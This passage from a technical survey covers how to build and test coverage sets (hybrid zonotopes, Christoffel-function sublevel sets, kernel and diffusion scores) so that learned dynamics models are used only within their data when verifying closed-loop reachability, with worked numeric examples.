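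They write this rule as integer constraints for an optimiser. Each leaf has a binary variable, and exactly one variable per tree must equal 1. The constraints fix the variables of all shallow leaves at 0 and keep the point within the limits of the selected leaves. They used this to find good inputs to a trained model, a task that concerns one point at a time. Over 210 test problems, the forest reduced the gap between predicted and true values at the chosen point by an average of 81.6% compared with no restriction, while the convex hull reduced it by 49.9%.

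Shi and colleagues also tried limiting the distance to the nearest sample, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. This limit restricts points to a union of diamond-shaped balls around the samples, and it reduced the gap by 62.5%. Because it needs a 0–1 variable for every sample, they built the constraints from only the tenth of the data with the best outcomes.

The leaves of each tree in the forest fill the whole space, so the uncovered region consists of the shallow leaves of all the trees. The optimisation task does not use this property, but it helps with the containment test. J lies in the coverage set if it stays within the outer limits and touches none of these shallow leaves. A forest of 100 trees with a depth threshold of 6 has at most 6,400 of them, and one linear programme per leaf can decide whether a zonotope touches it. However, a deep leaf can still contain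 much empty space, since the random splits do not depend on the model's error.

### Containment across seams

For a union of balls or boxes, the quickest test looks for a single member that contains all of J. If J lies in a box with centre c and half-widths wⱼ, its farthest possible distance from a sample z is

√(Σⱼ(|cⱼ − zⱼ| + wⱼ)²).

If this is at most r, J lies in the ball around z. For two boxes, the software only compares their limits.

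This test is sufficient, but it often fails even when J is inside the union. For π(x) = −x with x between 0.5 and 1, J is a segment of length 0.71, which cannot fit in a single ball of radius 0.1, although the balls around log A's samples may together cover all of it.

One remedy is to split J into pieces and find a member for each. This works if neighbouring members overlap, because small enough pieces then always fit into one of them. If two boxes only touch, splitting may never finish. For example, if they meet at x = 1/3 and the software repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, no cut falls on 1/3, so one piece always straddles the point where they meet.

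The other remedy is to remove the covered parts of J and check whether anything remains. When J and the members are boxes, removing one member leaves at most 2d smaller boxes. The software then removes the next member from each of these. If nothing remains at the end, the union covers J. The number of pieces can grow quickly, so it helps to first discard the members that don't intersect J.

On a grid, the software can list the cells that J touches and check that they are all occupied. But in 14 dimensions, a J that spans three cells along each axis can touch up to 3¹⁴ (about 4.8 million) cells.

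### Hybrid zonotopes and the uncovered remainder

*Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced a format that can represent a union as one set. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope with additional generators whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1. On a line, for example, the set of all 3β + α with α between −1 and 1 and β equal to −1 or 1 consists of the intervals from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one constrained zonotope, which may be empty. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) reports that hybrid zonotopes are exactly the finite unions of constrained zonotopes, and that simple matrix formulas give their exact unions and intersections. Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so each ball in a union must first be replaced with an inscribed polytope.

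*Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (Robbins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives three formulas for the union of sets, which produce representations of different sizes. For 1,000 equal boxes in 14 dimensions, the two general formulas need 28,000 and 15,000 continuous coefficients. The third, for ordinary zonotopes, needs only 28 because the boxes share their generators. All three need 1,000 binary coefficients, one per box.

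J can take the same form. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) describes the exact graph of a neural network with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. If the network is the controller and the input set is R_k, this graph is J_k. Each hidden unit adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations.

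Hybrid zonotopes can also represent the difference between two sets, so the software can compute J \ C, the part of J outside C. A mixed-integer solver then searches for coefficients that satisfy all its equations. If none exist, J \ C is empty and C contains J. If the solver finds some, they give a specific state and action outside C, which helps in deciding where to collect more data.

An equivalent formulation for boxes shows why this can be slow. The solver searches for a point of J that violates at least one of each box's 2d limits. With one binary variable per limit, 100 boxes in 14 dimensions need 2,800 binary variables. Chung and Kousik note that checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

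Seams can also cause false alarms here, because Chung and Kousik define the difference so that it removes only the interior of the second set. If two boxes share a face, removing them one after the other leaves behind the part of J on that face. The engineer can prevent this by using overlapping boxes wherever the data support them.

Solvers save time by first letting the binary coefficients take any value between their two limits, which produces a larger convex set called the convex relaxation. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) gives a union formula whose relaxation equals the convex hull, the smallest possible, provided the same is true of the original sets. Intersections may not preserve this property. Relaxing the remainder is safe because if the larger set is empty, so is the remainder, but relaxing C itself is unsafe because the result contains the convex hull of C, which for the pooled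 logs is the whole rectangle.

A fast approximate solver can help only with rejecting J. It might quickly find an uncovered pair in the remainder, but if it finds none, one may still exist, so approving J takes a complete search. Robbins and colleagues developed such a solver for motion planning, and it found a valid plan within a second in 90 of 100 random traffic scenarios.

Chung and Kousik also extend the check to give a margin as well as a yes or no. They scale the set of inputs up or down and compute the smallest scale at which the network's outputs touch an unsafe region. If the engineer treats the pairs outside C as unsafe, a result of 1.2 means R_k could grow by 20% before some pair reached the edge of C. They use this number to train networks with up to 240 hidden units to avoid unsafe regions. The same approach could train a controller to stay within the data, although they did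 not test this.

### Growth with dimension

Filling the cube [−1, 1]^d with boxes of half-width 0.1 takes 10 boxes per axis, or 10^d in total. The table compares that number with a log of nine million samples, the size of the quadrotor's training set. If the samples formed a regular grid, the number along each axis would be the d-th root of nine million.

| Joint dimension | Boxes needed | Samples per axis with 9 million samples |
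|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 55 |
| 6 | 1 million | 14 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 3.8 |
| 14 | 10¹⁴ | 3.1 |

The quadrotor has 12 dimensions, so even nine million samples would form a grid with fewer than four points per axis. Its recorded angles range only from −0.157 to 0.157 radians, so the region to cover is smaller than the full cube. Nine million balls still need a radius of at least 0.32 to cover it, based on a comparison of volumes. A ball that large around a level quadrotor reaches angles twice as large as any in the data. Rescaling the variables would remove this imbalance, but the radius would still be large relative to their ranges.

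Covering the robot arm's 14-dimensional space would take 10¹⁴ boxes, but the planner worked with 2,475 samples because it had to cover only a tube around the expert's trajectories. A fixed controller also shrinks the region to cover, because its state-action pairs form a surface with only as many dimensions as the state. For the drone with ten state variables and four actions, covering that surface at the same resolution takes on the order of 10¹⁰ boxes instead of 10¹⁴. This is still far too many if the state can vary freely in all ten directions, but a reachable set that stays close to a few recorded manoeuvres can need far fewer.

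## Sublevel sets of a function fitted to the samples

A union of boxes may need many members to follow a curved boundary, and testing containment across their seams can require a mixed-integer solver. A sublevel set replaces the list of members with one inequality,

C = {z : s(z) ≤ α},

where the function s is small where samples are dense and large elsewhere, and α is a threshold. For example, s = (x² + u² − 1)² with α = 0.04 gives a ring with a hole in the middle, and s = (x² − 1)² + u² with α = 0.25 gives two separate islands around x = −1 and x = 1. Some of the earlier shapes also have this form. An ellipsoid is a sublevel set of a quadratic function, and a union of equal balls is a sublevel set of the distance to the nearest sample. Lowering α always gives a subset of the original set, so an engineer can shrink C safely without refitting s.

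### The inverse Christoffel function

The inverse Christoffel function is a polynomial that the engineer computes from averages over the samples, without any optimisation. The engineer first chooses an order q and collects all products of coordinates up to degree q in a monomial vector v(z). For one state, one action and q = 2, this vector is

v = (1, x, u, x², xu, u²).

In d dimensions it has (d + q choose q) entries. The moment matrix M averages the products of these entries over the N samples:

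M = (1/N) Σ v(zᵢ)v(zᵢ)ᵀ.

The function and its threshold are then

s(z) = v(z)ᵀM⁻¹v(z) and α = max s(zᵢ) over all samples.

*Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains why this function separates data from empty space. The value 1/s(z) is the smallest possible average of P² over the samples, among all polynomials P of degree at most q with P(z) = 1. If z is far from the data, P can equal 1 at z and stay close to zero at every sample, so the smallest average is tiny and s(z) is large. If z is among the samples, P cannot fall quickly enough to be close to zero at the samples near z, so s(z) stays moderate.

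Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*, show that order 1 gives

s(z) = 1 + (z − m)ᵀS⁻¹(z − m),

where m is the sample mean and S the covariance matrix. Its sublevel sets are therefore the covariance ellipsoids. They also prove that changing the units or rotating the axes leaves the set unchanged, so the engineer does not have to choose a scaling.

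Order 2 can do more. If equal numbers of samples fill logs A and B evenly, the formula works out as

s(x, u) = 1 + 3x² + 2.88u² + 4.89x²u² + 11.25(x² − 0.333)² + 55.8(u² − x² − 0.013)².

The last term is close to zero along the arms of the X, where u² ≈ x², and grows quickly between them, so the set bends towards the X. The largest value in the data is 30.4, at the tips of the arms. The pair (1, −0.5) has a value of 43.5, so C excludes it.

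C is still a loose fit, with an area of about 3.9, compared with 7.6 for the order-1 ellipse, 4.8 for the convex hull and 1.52 for the data. At x = 0 it includes actions up to 0.83, although the logs contain none above 0.2. The controller −0.5x stays inside C up to |x| = 0.91 instead of 0.4. Lowering α to 17 reduces this limit to 0.78 and keeps the centre line of both arms, but cuts off their tips.

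Higher orders can capture finer detail. Lasserre and Pauwels use order 8 for samples close to a ring. But higher orders also require a larger matrix M, which has one row and one column for each monomial. In 14 dimensions, M has 120 rows for order 2 and 3,060 for order 4. Once the engineer has inverted M, the time to evaluate s doesn't depend on the length of the log.

M has no inverse if some nonzero polynomial of degree at most q is zero at every sample. A singular M can therefore reveal data with no thickness. Samples on the curve u = −x³, which pass the rank test for linear identification, make M singular at order 3. Software often adds a small multiple σ² of the identity matrix to M to keep the inversion stable, which hides the singularity. If log A had no disturbance, all its samples would lie on the line u = −x. With order 1 and σ² = 0.001, C would still contain actions up to 0.08 from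 this line at x = 0. This thickness comes entirely from σ², which also makes the set depend on the units again.

### What the sample bound guarantees

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, give a guarantee for a finite number of independent samples. Let η be the share of the sampling distribution that C may miss, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C contains at least a share 1 − η of the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

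N ≥ (5/η)·(log(4/δ) + (d + 2q choose d)·log(40/η)).

The binomial coefficient counts the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2q. It limits the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexibly the possible sets can separate points. For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires these numbers of samples:

| Order | 2 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 62,000 | 81,000 |
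| 2 | 10,900 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 30,900 | 84 million | 214 million |

The robot arm of Knuth and colleagues, with 2,475 samples in 14 dimensions, falls far short even at order 1.

For a coverage set, this guarantee limits only the less serious error. It ensures that C rejects few pairs drawn from the recorded distribution, which limits false alarms as long as the system operates as it did before. It does not limit how much empty space C contains, so even the entire joint space would satisfy it.

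Devonport and colleagues used the method to estimate reachable sets of states, not sets of state-action pairs. The theorem also applies to pairs because it holds for any distribution, but the samples must be independent. In their experiments, each sample is the final state of a separate simulation. An engineer could get independent pairs from a control log by keeping only one from each run, but this would leave far fewer samples.

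The first system was a Duffing oscillator, a two-state system whose motion can be chaotic. With order 10, η = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the bound required 156,626 samples. The estimated set was not convex and excluded an empty region inside the cloud of samples. Only one of 46,052 new samples fell outside the set, although the guarantee allowed 5%, so the bound was very conservative.

The second system was a quadrotor with six state variables. At order 4, the bound required 2,009,600 samples for the full state but only 32,292 for position and altitude alone. Using the smaller number is valid when the safety requirement concerns only those two variables, but a coverage set cannot omit the others if the model depends on them. In a third test, on road traffic, the order-10 set resembled a slanted parallelogram and showed how much of the best axis-aligned box was empty.

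*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) uses Christoffel sets as an independent check on sampled reachable sets of robot arms with two to four links.

### Fewer samples for the same guarantee

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) notes that VC bounds are often loose because they treat every set in the class alike. A PAC-Bayes bound instead depends on how far the data shift a probability distribution over possible sets that was chosen beforehand. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport and colleagues, 2021) applies a PAC-Bayes bound with η = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. This reduced the number of samples from 70,307 to 11,000 for the oscillator, from 14,587 to 6,000 for the quadrotor and from 70,307 to 10,000 for the traffic model. The engineer can't know in advance how many samples are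 needed, so the algorithm adds them in batches until the bound is good enough.

This version needs a threshold fixed beforehand. The paper suggests (d + 2q choose d)/η because the numerator is supposed to be the average of s over the distribution. Lasserre and Pauwels prove that the average is (d + q choose q), the number of monomials. For order 10 in two dimensions, that is 66 instead of 231, so the suggested threshold is 3.5 times as high as is needed for the argument to hold. A higher threshold does not weaken the guarantee, but it makes the coverage set larger than necessary.

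Testing C on new samples requires far fewer of them. By the binomial formula that Paccagnan and colleagues describe, if 135 new independent samples all fall in C, then C contains at least 95% of the distribution with 99.9% confidence, in any number of dimensions. Their own method, Pick-to-Learn, gives a guarantee without setting samples aside for testing. It fits a set to a few samples, adds the sample that the set misses most badly, and refits until the set contains all the others. The guarantee is stronger when the fit uses fewer samples. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the threshold of a Christoffel set.

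The order must be suitable whatever the threshold. For regions with a smooth boundary and a density that stays above zero there, Vu and colleagues prove that the Hausdorff distance between the Christoffel set and the region shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/(d+2)) for n samples in d dimensions. Halving the distance takes about 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and 65,000 times as many in 14, somewhat more than for a union of balls. The order has to grow with the number of samples. In their two-dimensional tests, with an order of about 2n^(1/4), large samples recovered a region with a hole and one made of four separate pieces.

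### Kernels and Gaussian-process variance

The monomials enter s only through the inner products v(z)ᵀv(z′). The longer paper by Devonport and colleagues replaces these with a kernel k(z, z′), a function that measures how similar two points are. After rescaling, this gives

s(z) = k(z, z) − k_D(z)ᵀ(K + σ₀²I)⁻¹k_D(z),

where k_D(z) lists the similarities between z and the samples, K contains those between the samples, and σ₀² is a noise setting.

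The same formula gives the posterior variance in Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Observing the function at the samples reduces the uncertainty nearby, and the posterior variance measures the uncertainty that remains. The points where this variance is low therefore form a kernel version of a Christoffel set.

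The variance formula uses the sample positions but not the next states observed there. With fixed settings, the variance is therefore the same whether the learned model g predicts those next states well or badly.

In their experiments, Devonport and colleagues use the kernel

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ)²)

with a length scale ℓ of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.15. If σ₀² is negligible, the set includes at least a ball of radius 0.14 around every sample. A larger σ₀² filters out isolated readings. With σ₀² = 0.5, a single sample far from the others has a variance of 0.33 and stays outside the set, while three samples in almost the same place bring the variance down to 0.14.

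The main drawback is the N × N matrix K. With 30,000 to 35,000 samples, the kernel version took 325 to 506 seconds, compared with 4 to 13 seconds for the polynomial version with the PAC-Bayes bound. Devonport and colleagues therefore also try the Nyström approximation, which replaces K with a simpler matrix. It never raises the variance, so it can only enlarge the set, which is unsafe for C. Dropping samples instead is safe because, with α and the kernel settings fixed, it never reduces the variance.

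### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine also places a smooth bump around samples, but it chooses a weight for each one. Schweidtmann and colleagues write the set as

C = {z : Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ}.

Changing the sign of both sides turns this into a sublevel set. Training solves a convex quadratic programme for the weights aᵢ, which sum to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(νN). It also yields the threshold ρ. Samples well inside the boundary get zero weight, so only the remaining samples, the support vectors, determine the set.

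The parameter ν is an upper limit on the share of samples left outside and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors. With ν = 0.03 and 10,000 samples, at most 300 samples are outside and at least 300 are support vectors. An engineer who expects about 3% of the readings to be false can set ν to about 0.03.

The parameter γ sets the width of the bumps, which fall to about a third of their height at a distance of 1/√γ. A large γ gives narrow bumps, and the set can break up into islands around individual samples, while a small γ gives wide bumps that can fill holes and notches. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe this effect the other way round, which contradicts their printed formula, but their selection rule agrees with the formula. They lower γ gradually until the number of support vectors stops falling much, and they add that choosing γ automatically is difficult. One risk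 for a coverage set is a γ low enough to close real gaps.

Wang, Chen and colleagues use a closely related classifier to estimate reachable sets in *Data-driven reachability analysis of Lipschitz nonlinear systems via support vector data description*.

### Bounding the function over the joint reachable set

J lies in C exactly when the maximum of s over J is at most α. This maximum can be difficult to find, but an upper bound on it is enough for the test. If the bound is at most α, J lies in C. If the bound is higher, J may still lie in C, so a loose bound can cause the test to reject a set that C contains, but never to accept one that it doesn't. Evaluating s at selected points of J or running a local optimiser can show that J is not contained in C, but cannot confirm that it is, because either method may miss the maximum.

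The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval arithmetic, which replaces each variable in the formula with its range and computes the range of the result. For the pooled logs and the controller π(x) = −x with x between 0.5 and 1, the true maximum of s is 16.8, well below the threshold of 30.4. But in interval arithmetic x² and u² vary independently between 0.25 and 1, so the term that should be almost zero contributes 32.5. The resulting bound is 49.3, which exceeds the threshold and raises a false alarm.

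Splitting the range of x at 0.75 fixes this. The bounds for the two halves are 12.4 and 28.1, and both pass. Alternatively, the tool can substitute u = −x into s before computing the ranges, which gives the exact maximum of 16.8 without splitting. For a neural controller, it can substitute a linear approximation plus an interval that bounds the approximation error. Substitution is preferable in many dimensions, because halving the range of each of 14 variables produces 16,384 pieces.

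Bernstein coefficients often give tighter bounds for polynomials than interval arithmetic does. On the interval from 0 to 1, any polynomial of degree n is a combination of the functions (n choose i)tⁱ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Its value at every t is therefore a weighted average of its coefficients in this form and cannot exceed the largest one. For t − t², whose maximum is 0.25, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, while the Bernstein coefficients, which are 0, 0.5 and 0, give 0.5. Splitting the interval in half makes the Bernstein bound exact.

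If J is a zonotope, substituting c + Gβ for z, where β is the vector of the zonotope's coefficients, turns s into a polynomial over a cube, and the same method works. However, the number of polynomial coefficients grows quickly with the number of generators p. An order-2 function has degree 4, so it can have up to 5^p coefficients, or about six billion for p = 14.

A sum-of-squares certificate proves the bound through an algebraic identity. Suppose J is the set where the polynomials h₁, …, h_r are all at least zero. The solver looks for polynomials σ₀, …, σ_r, each a sum of squares, such that

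α − s(z) = σ₀(z) + σ₁(z)h₁(z) + … + σ_r(z)h_r(z).

On J, every term on the right is at least zero, so s(z) ≤ α. For t − t² ≤ 0.25, the certificate is 0.25 − t + t² = (t − 0.5)². Once the engineer limits the degrees of the σᵢ, the search for a certificate becomes a semidefinite programme. J may still lie in C even if no certificate of that degree exists. In 14 dimensions, with an order-2 function and a σ₀ of degree 4, the matrix for σ₀ has 120 rows, which is manageable. An order-4 function needs 3,060 rows.

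Kernel functions have simple bounds over a box, although they are not polynomials. In the support vector machine, each kernel function is centred on a support vector and is lowest over the box at the corner farthest from that vector. The weighted sum of these lowest values is a lower bound on the whole sum, and the box passes if this bound is at least ρ. The bound is loose for large boxes because the farthest corner differs between support vectors. For Gaussian-process variance, a tool can compute an upper bound from a single sample near the box, since the remaining samples can only lower the variance.

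Global optimisers automate the splitting. The solver of Schweidtmann and colleagues repeatedly divides the region and bounds the functions on each part. The bounds use the kernel's convex and concave envelopes, which are the tightest convex function below it and the tightest concave function above it. They minimised a neural network's prediction over a set defined by a support vector machine. A containment test would instead optimise the support vector machine's function over J, a related problem that they did not test. In their two-dimensional examples with 48 to 103 support vectors, the solver took 0.19 to 0.75 seconds when it split only the two input variables. When it also treated intermediate results as variables, it took at least 140 seconds and sometimes reached the 1,000-second time limit.

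### Scores from diffusion models

A neural network can also provide s. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from samples. To score a state, they add a little random noise to it and measure the network's error in predicting that noise. The error tends to be small for states like those in the training data and larger for others. They use separate samples to set the threshold.

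Overlap here is the area shared by the estimated and reference reachable sets, divided by the area of their union. On a Duffing oscillator with a million trajectories, the overlap was 0.887 for the diffusion score and 0.381 for the best Christoffel set, which was 2.6 times the size of the reference set. Above order 14, the polynomial developed spurious oscillations, and its overlap fell to 0.170 at order 20. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the thresholds, because the Christoffel set excluded no reachable test states while the diffusion set used most of its permitted 0.1% miss rate. On the quadrotor's position and altitude, the overlap was 0.827 for the diffusion score and 0.583 for the Christoffel set.

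The diffusion score also worked for a simulated chemical reaction with 8,192 state variables, far too many for a polynomial. But these experiments tested individual states, while a containment test would have to bound the score over all of J. Each score averages 24 network evaluations with random noise, so the engineer would first have to fix the noise to get a definite set. The largest network for the oscillator has 107.5 million parameters. One with 4.1 million still reached an overlap of 0.867 and would be a more realistic starting point, though bounding even this smaller network over J could produce many false alarms.

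## Checking a closed loop step by step

Each shape described so far comes with a test of whether C contains a given J. To verify a closed loop, the engineer runs this test at every step of the reachability computation. The inputs are the learned model g, the controller π, the set R₀ of possible initial states, the coverage set C, and a number ε that bounds the model's error everywhere in C. Starting from k = 0, the tool repeats these steps:

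1. Form J_k, a set that contains the pair (x, π(x)) for every state x in R_k.
2. Test whether C contains J_k.
3. If it does, apply g to every pair in J_k, enlarge the result by ε in every direction to get R_{k+1}, and move on to the next k.
4. If it doesn't, split R_k into smaller sets or compute a tighter J_k, and test again. If neither helps, stop.

Predicting K steps ahead takes K tests, one on each of the sets J₀ to J_{K−1}. The final state set needs no test because the tool doesn't apply the model to it.

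### Why the test comes before the prediction

The procedure is a proof by induction that the real state at step k lies in R_k. This is true at step 0 by the choice of R₀. If it is true at step k, the real state-action pair lies in J_k, and also in C when J_k passes the test. For pairs in C, the real next state is at most ε from the prediction. R_{k+1} contains everything within ε of the predictions, so it contains the real next state.

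In this argument, the test serves only to justify using ε. If J_k fails, R_k is still valid, because it depends only on earlier tests. But nothing guarantees that R_{k+1} or any later set contains the real state. A later set can lie well inside C and pass its own test even though the real state is outside that set.

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) treat the model error as a disturbance of at most ε added to the network's prediction. Their equation for the disturbed system includes the condition that the state lies in the region where they have certified ε. Software can easily drop this condition, because it can add ε to a set whether or not the set lies in that region.

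Outside the trusted domain, feedback can increase tracking error. In the quadrotor experiments of Knuth and colleagues, plans that ignored the trusted domain had an average maximum tracking error of 4.3 when the quadrotor replayed the planned actions, and 10.6 when it used a feedback controller based on the learned model. The controller's corrections increased the error because the model was wrong about their effects.

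The same paper uses an induction like the one above to show that the real system stays within ε of a plan. At each step, its controller picks an action that would return the system exactly to the plan if the model were correct, so only the error from the latest step remains. A fixed controller usually removes only part of each error. If the closed loop shrinks differences between states by a factor a < 1 at every step, the accumulated error stays below ε/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more, this bound does not apply, and R_k may grow until a test fails.

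When the bound ε holds only with some probability, that probability applies once to the whole run, because every step uses the same bound. Knuth and colleagues estimate three Lipschitz constants, each valid with probability 0.975, so their guarantee holds for all time with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. If each step instead had a separate 0.975 guarantee, the failure probabilities would sum to 1 after 40 steps, and adding them up would leave no guarantee.

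### A run that passes

For log A, C is the band with |x| ≤ 1 and |x + u| ≤ 0.2. In this example, the model is x⁺ = x + 0.5u with an error bound of 0.05, the controller is π(x) = −0.8x, and the initial states lie between 0.5 and 0.9. Under this controller, x + u = 0.2x, and the model predicts a next state of 0.6x.

| Step | States | Largest x + u | Predicted next states | Next states with error bound |
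|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.118 | 0.15 to 0.354 | 0.10 to 0.404 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.404 | 0.081 | 0.06 to 0.2424 | 0.01 to 0.2924 |

All three tests pass, so the real state after three steps is between 0.01 and 0.2924, provided the error bound holds throughout the band.

The engineer can cover all later steps with one more calculation. From any state between −0.125 and 0.9, the next state is between −0.125 and 0.59, which is within the same range. Every pair over this range has |x + u| ≤ 0.18, so the system never leaves the band. Knuth and colleagues similarly extend their guarantee beyond the end of a plan by checking that the controller can return the system to the final state from anywhere within ε of it.

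The first test passes by only 0.02. If the controller reads the state from a sensor with an error of up to m, the action can change by up to 0.8m, so the test still passes only if m is at most 0.025. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes such measurement noise in its reachable sets. The noise must also be included in J for a coverage test.

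### Keeping each action with its state

The run above relies on each state having only one action. If software stores the states as [0.5, 0.9] and the actions separately as [−0.72, −0.4], it no longer tracks which action goes with which state and has to allow every combination. The sum x + u then ranges from 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22 to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the first test fails. The next state set also grows, from [0.25, 0.59] to [0.09, 0.75].

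In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) keep the link between state and action by labelling the coefficient of every generator. In the example, the state is x = 0.7 + 0.2s₁, where the symbol s₁ can take any value between −1 and 1. The action, u = −0.56 − 0.16s₁, uses the same symbol. Adding the two gives 0.14 + 0.04s₁, which has the correct range of 0.10 to 0.18. If the tool gave the action a new symbol s₂, the sum would be 0.14 + 0.2s₁ − 0.16s₂, and the range would again be −0.22 to 0.5.

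The next state is 0.42 + 0.12s₁ + 0.05t₁, where t₁ stands for the model error. The next action depends on this state, so it shares both s₁ and t₁. The model error at the following step can differ from the first, so it needs a new symbol, t₂. Reusing t₁ would treat the two errors as equal, and they might wrongly cancel. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) points out that an algorithm sometimes must destroy dependencies to remain correct. It also distinguishes the Minkowski sum, which drops dependencies between sets, from an exact sum that keeps them. For x + 0.5u, the Minkowski sum gives [0.14, 0.70] and the exact sum gives [0.30, 0.54].

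A neural controller isn't linear, so Trapiello and colleagues replace each of its units with a straight line plus an error term that has its own symbol. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 2, the output is within 1/3 of the line (2/3)z + 1/3. Carrying these lines through the network gives an action of the form

u = c_u + Gs + Ht,

where s contains the symbols of the state and t contains the new error symbols. Stacking this expression under the one for the state gives a zonotope that encloses J_k, ready for the containment test. Order reduction merges the least important symbols into new, independent ones, which loses part of the link but is safe for J.

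Only some set types can keep the link. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019) compare common ones in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*. Intervals cannot keep the link because they have no coefficients to carry it. Ellipsoids keep it under linear maps but lose it in Minkowski sums, and zonotopes keep it under all four operations compared. Trapiello and colleagues add that the link is also lost when an engineer chains one tool for the network with another for the dynamics, because each tool passes on only a plain set.

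Polynomial zonotopes extend the idea to curved sets by allowing products and powers of the coefficients. For a ReLU input between −1 and 2, the curve 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.125 has an error of at most 0.125, compared with 1/3 for the straight line. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) computes the set of actions in each control cycle and combines it with the state set, using a product that preserves the shared coefficients. The result encloses J_k, so the coverage test can run directly after this product.

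They attribute the tightness of their reachable sets to these preserved dependencies. On a benchmark with four state variables, their polynomial method took 13 seconds, while a tool that loses dependencies when it converts between set types took 2,040 seconds. The two tools also differ in other ways. On one small benchmark, the polynomial method failed where a competitor succeeded.

Another option is to compute J_k from the graph of a ReLU controller, which a hybrid zonotope can represent exactly. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) gives an algorithm that builds this graph layer by layer. The tool builds the graph once and intersects it with R_k at every step. The result is exactly J_k if R_k is a hybrid zonotope. For a linear model, *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues,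 2023) then obtains the next state set by multiplying J_k by a matrix, which is [1 0.5] for x⁺ = x + 0.5u.

The description grows by a fixed amount at each step. With 50 hidden units, 20 steps add 1,000 binary coefficients, and the containment test may have to search through their combinations. Replacing R_k with a simpler enclosing set stops the growth but makes J_k larger.

### Splitting, refining or stopping

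A tool that works with separate intervals can still pass the first test if it splits the initial states into small enough pieces. For a piece from a to b, the largest value of x + u is b − 0.8a, so the piece passes if b ≤ 0.2 + 0.8a. Starting from 0.5, the longest piece that passes ends at 0.6, the next at 0.68 and the one after that at 0.744. Eight pieces are enough to reach 0.9. The pieces have to get shorter because the controller's pairs get closer to the edge of the band as x grows. If the pieces are all the same width, they must all be short enough for the last one to pass, so the tool needs 16. If it halves only the pieces that fail, it needs nine.

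Splitting also tightens the predicted range of next states, from [0.09, 0.75] without splitting to [0.21, 0.60] with the nine pieces. The exact range is [0.25, 0.59]. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* combines splitting with linear programming and reports bounds ten times tighter than an earlier method's in half the computing time.

However, with ten state variables and 16 pieces along each, the tool would have to test about a trillion boxes. Trapiello and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the initial set along the variable whose symbols most influence the result. Preserving the link is still usually better, because in this example it makes splitting unnecessary.

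Before splitting, it helps to check whether the failure is real. Mathiesen and colleagues make a similar check when they certify an error bound ε for a network that approximates known dynamics. Their solver uses a simplified version of the dynamics to look for a point where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, they compute the error there using the true dynamics. If that error is within ε, the simplification caused the apparent violation, and they split the region. Otherwise, they report a counterexample.

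The same check works for a failed containment test. The engineer takes a pair in J_k that lies outside C and computes the controller's action at that state. For the separate intervals, the worst pair is (0.9, −0.4), but the controller's action at 0.9 is −0.72, so the pair never occurs and splitting may help. If the computed action matches the one in the pair, splitting cannot remove the pair as long as its state stays in R_k. At step 0, a match means the controller produces a pair outside C. At later steps, the state may be in R_k only because of earlier over-approximation, and recomputing those steps more tightly could remove the state.

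### A controller that a loose coverage set accepts

With π(x) = −0.5x and the same initial states, x + u lies between 0.25 and 0.45, so every pair is outside log A's band. Similarly, u − x lies between −1.35 and −0.75, so every pair is also outside log B's band. The test therefore fails, and no splitting or refinement can change this.

The product of ranges and the convex hull of the pooled logs are the same rectangle. It contains all these pairs, so the test passes with either as C. The tool then predicts next states between 0.375 and 0.675, or between 0.325 and 0.725 after adding the error bound.

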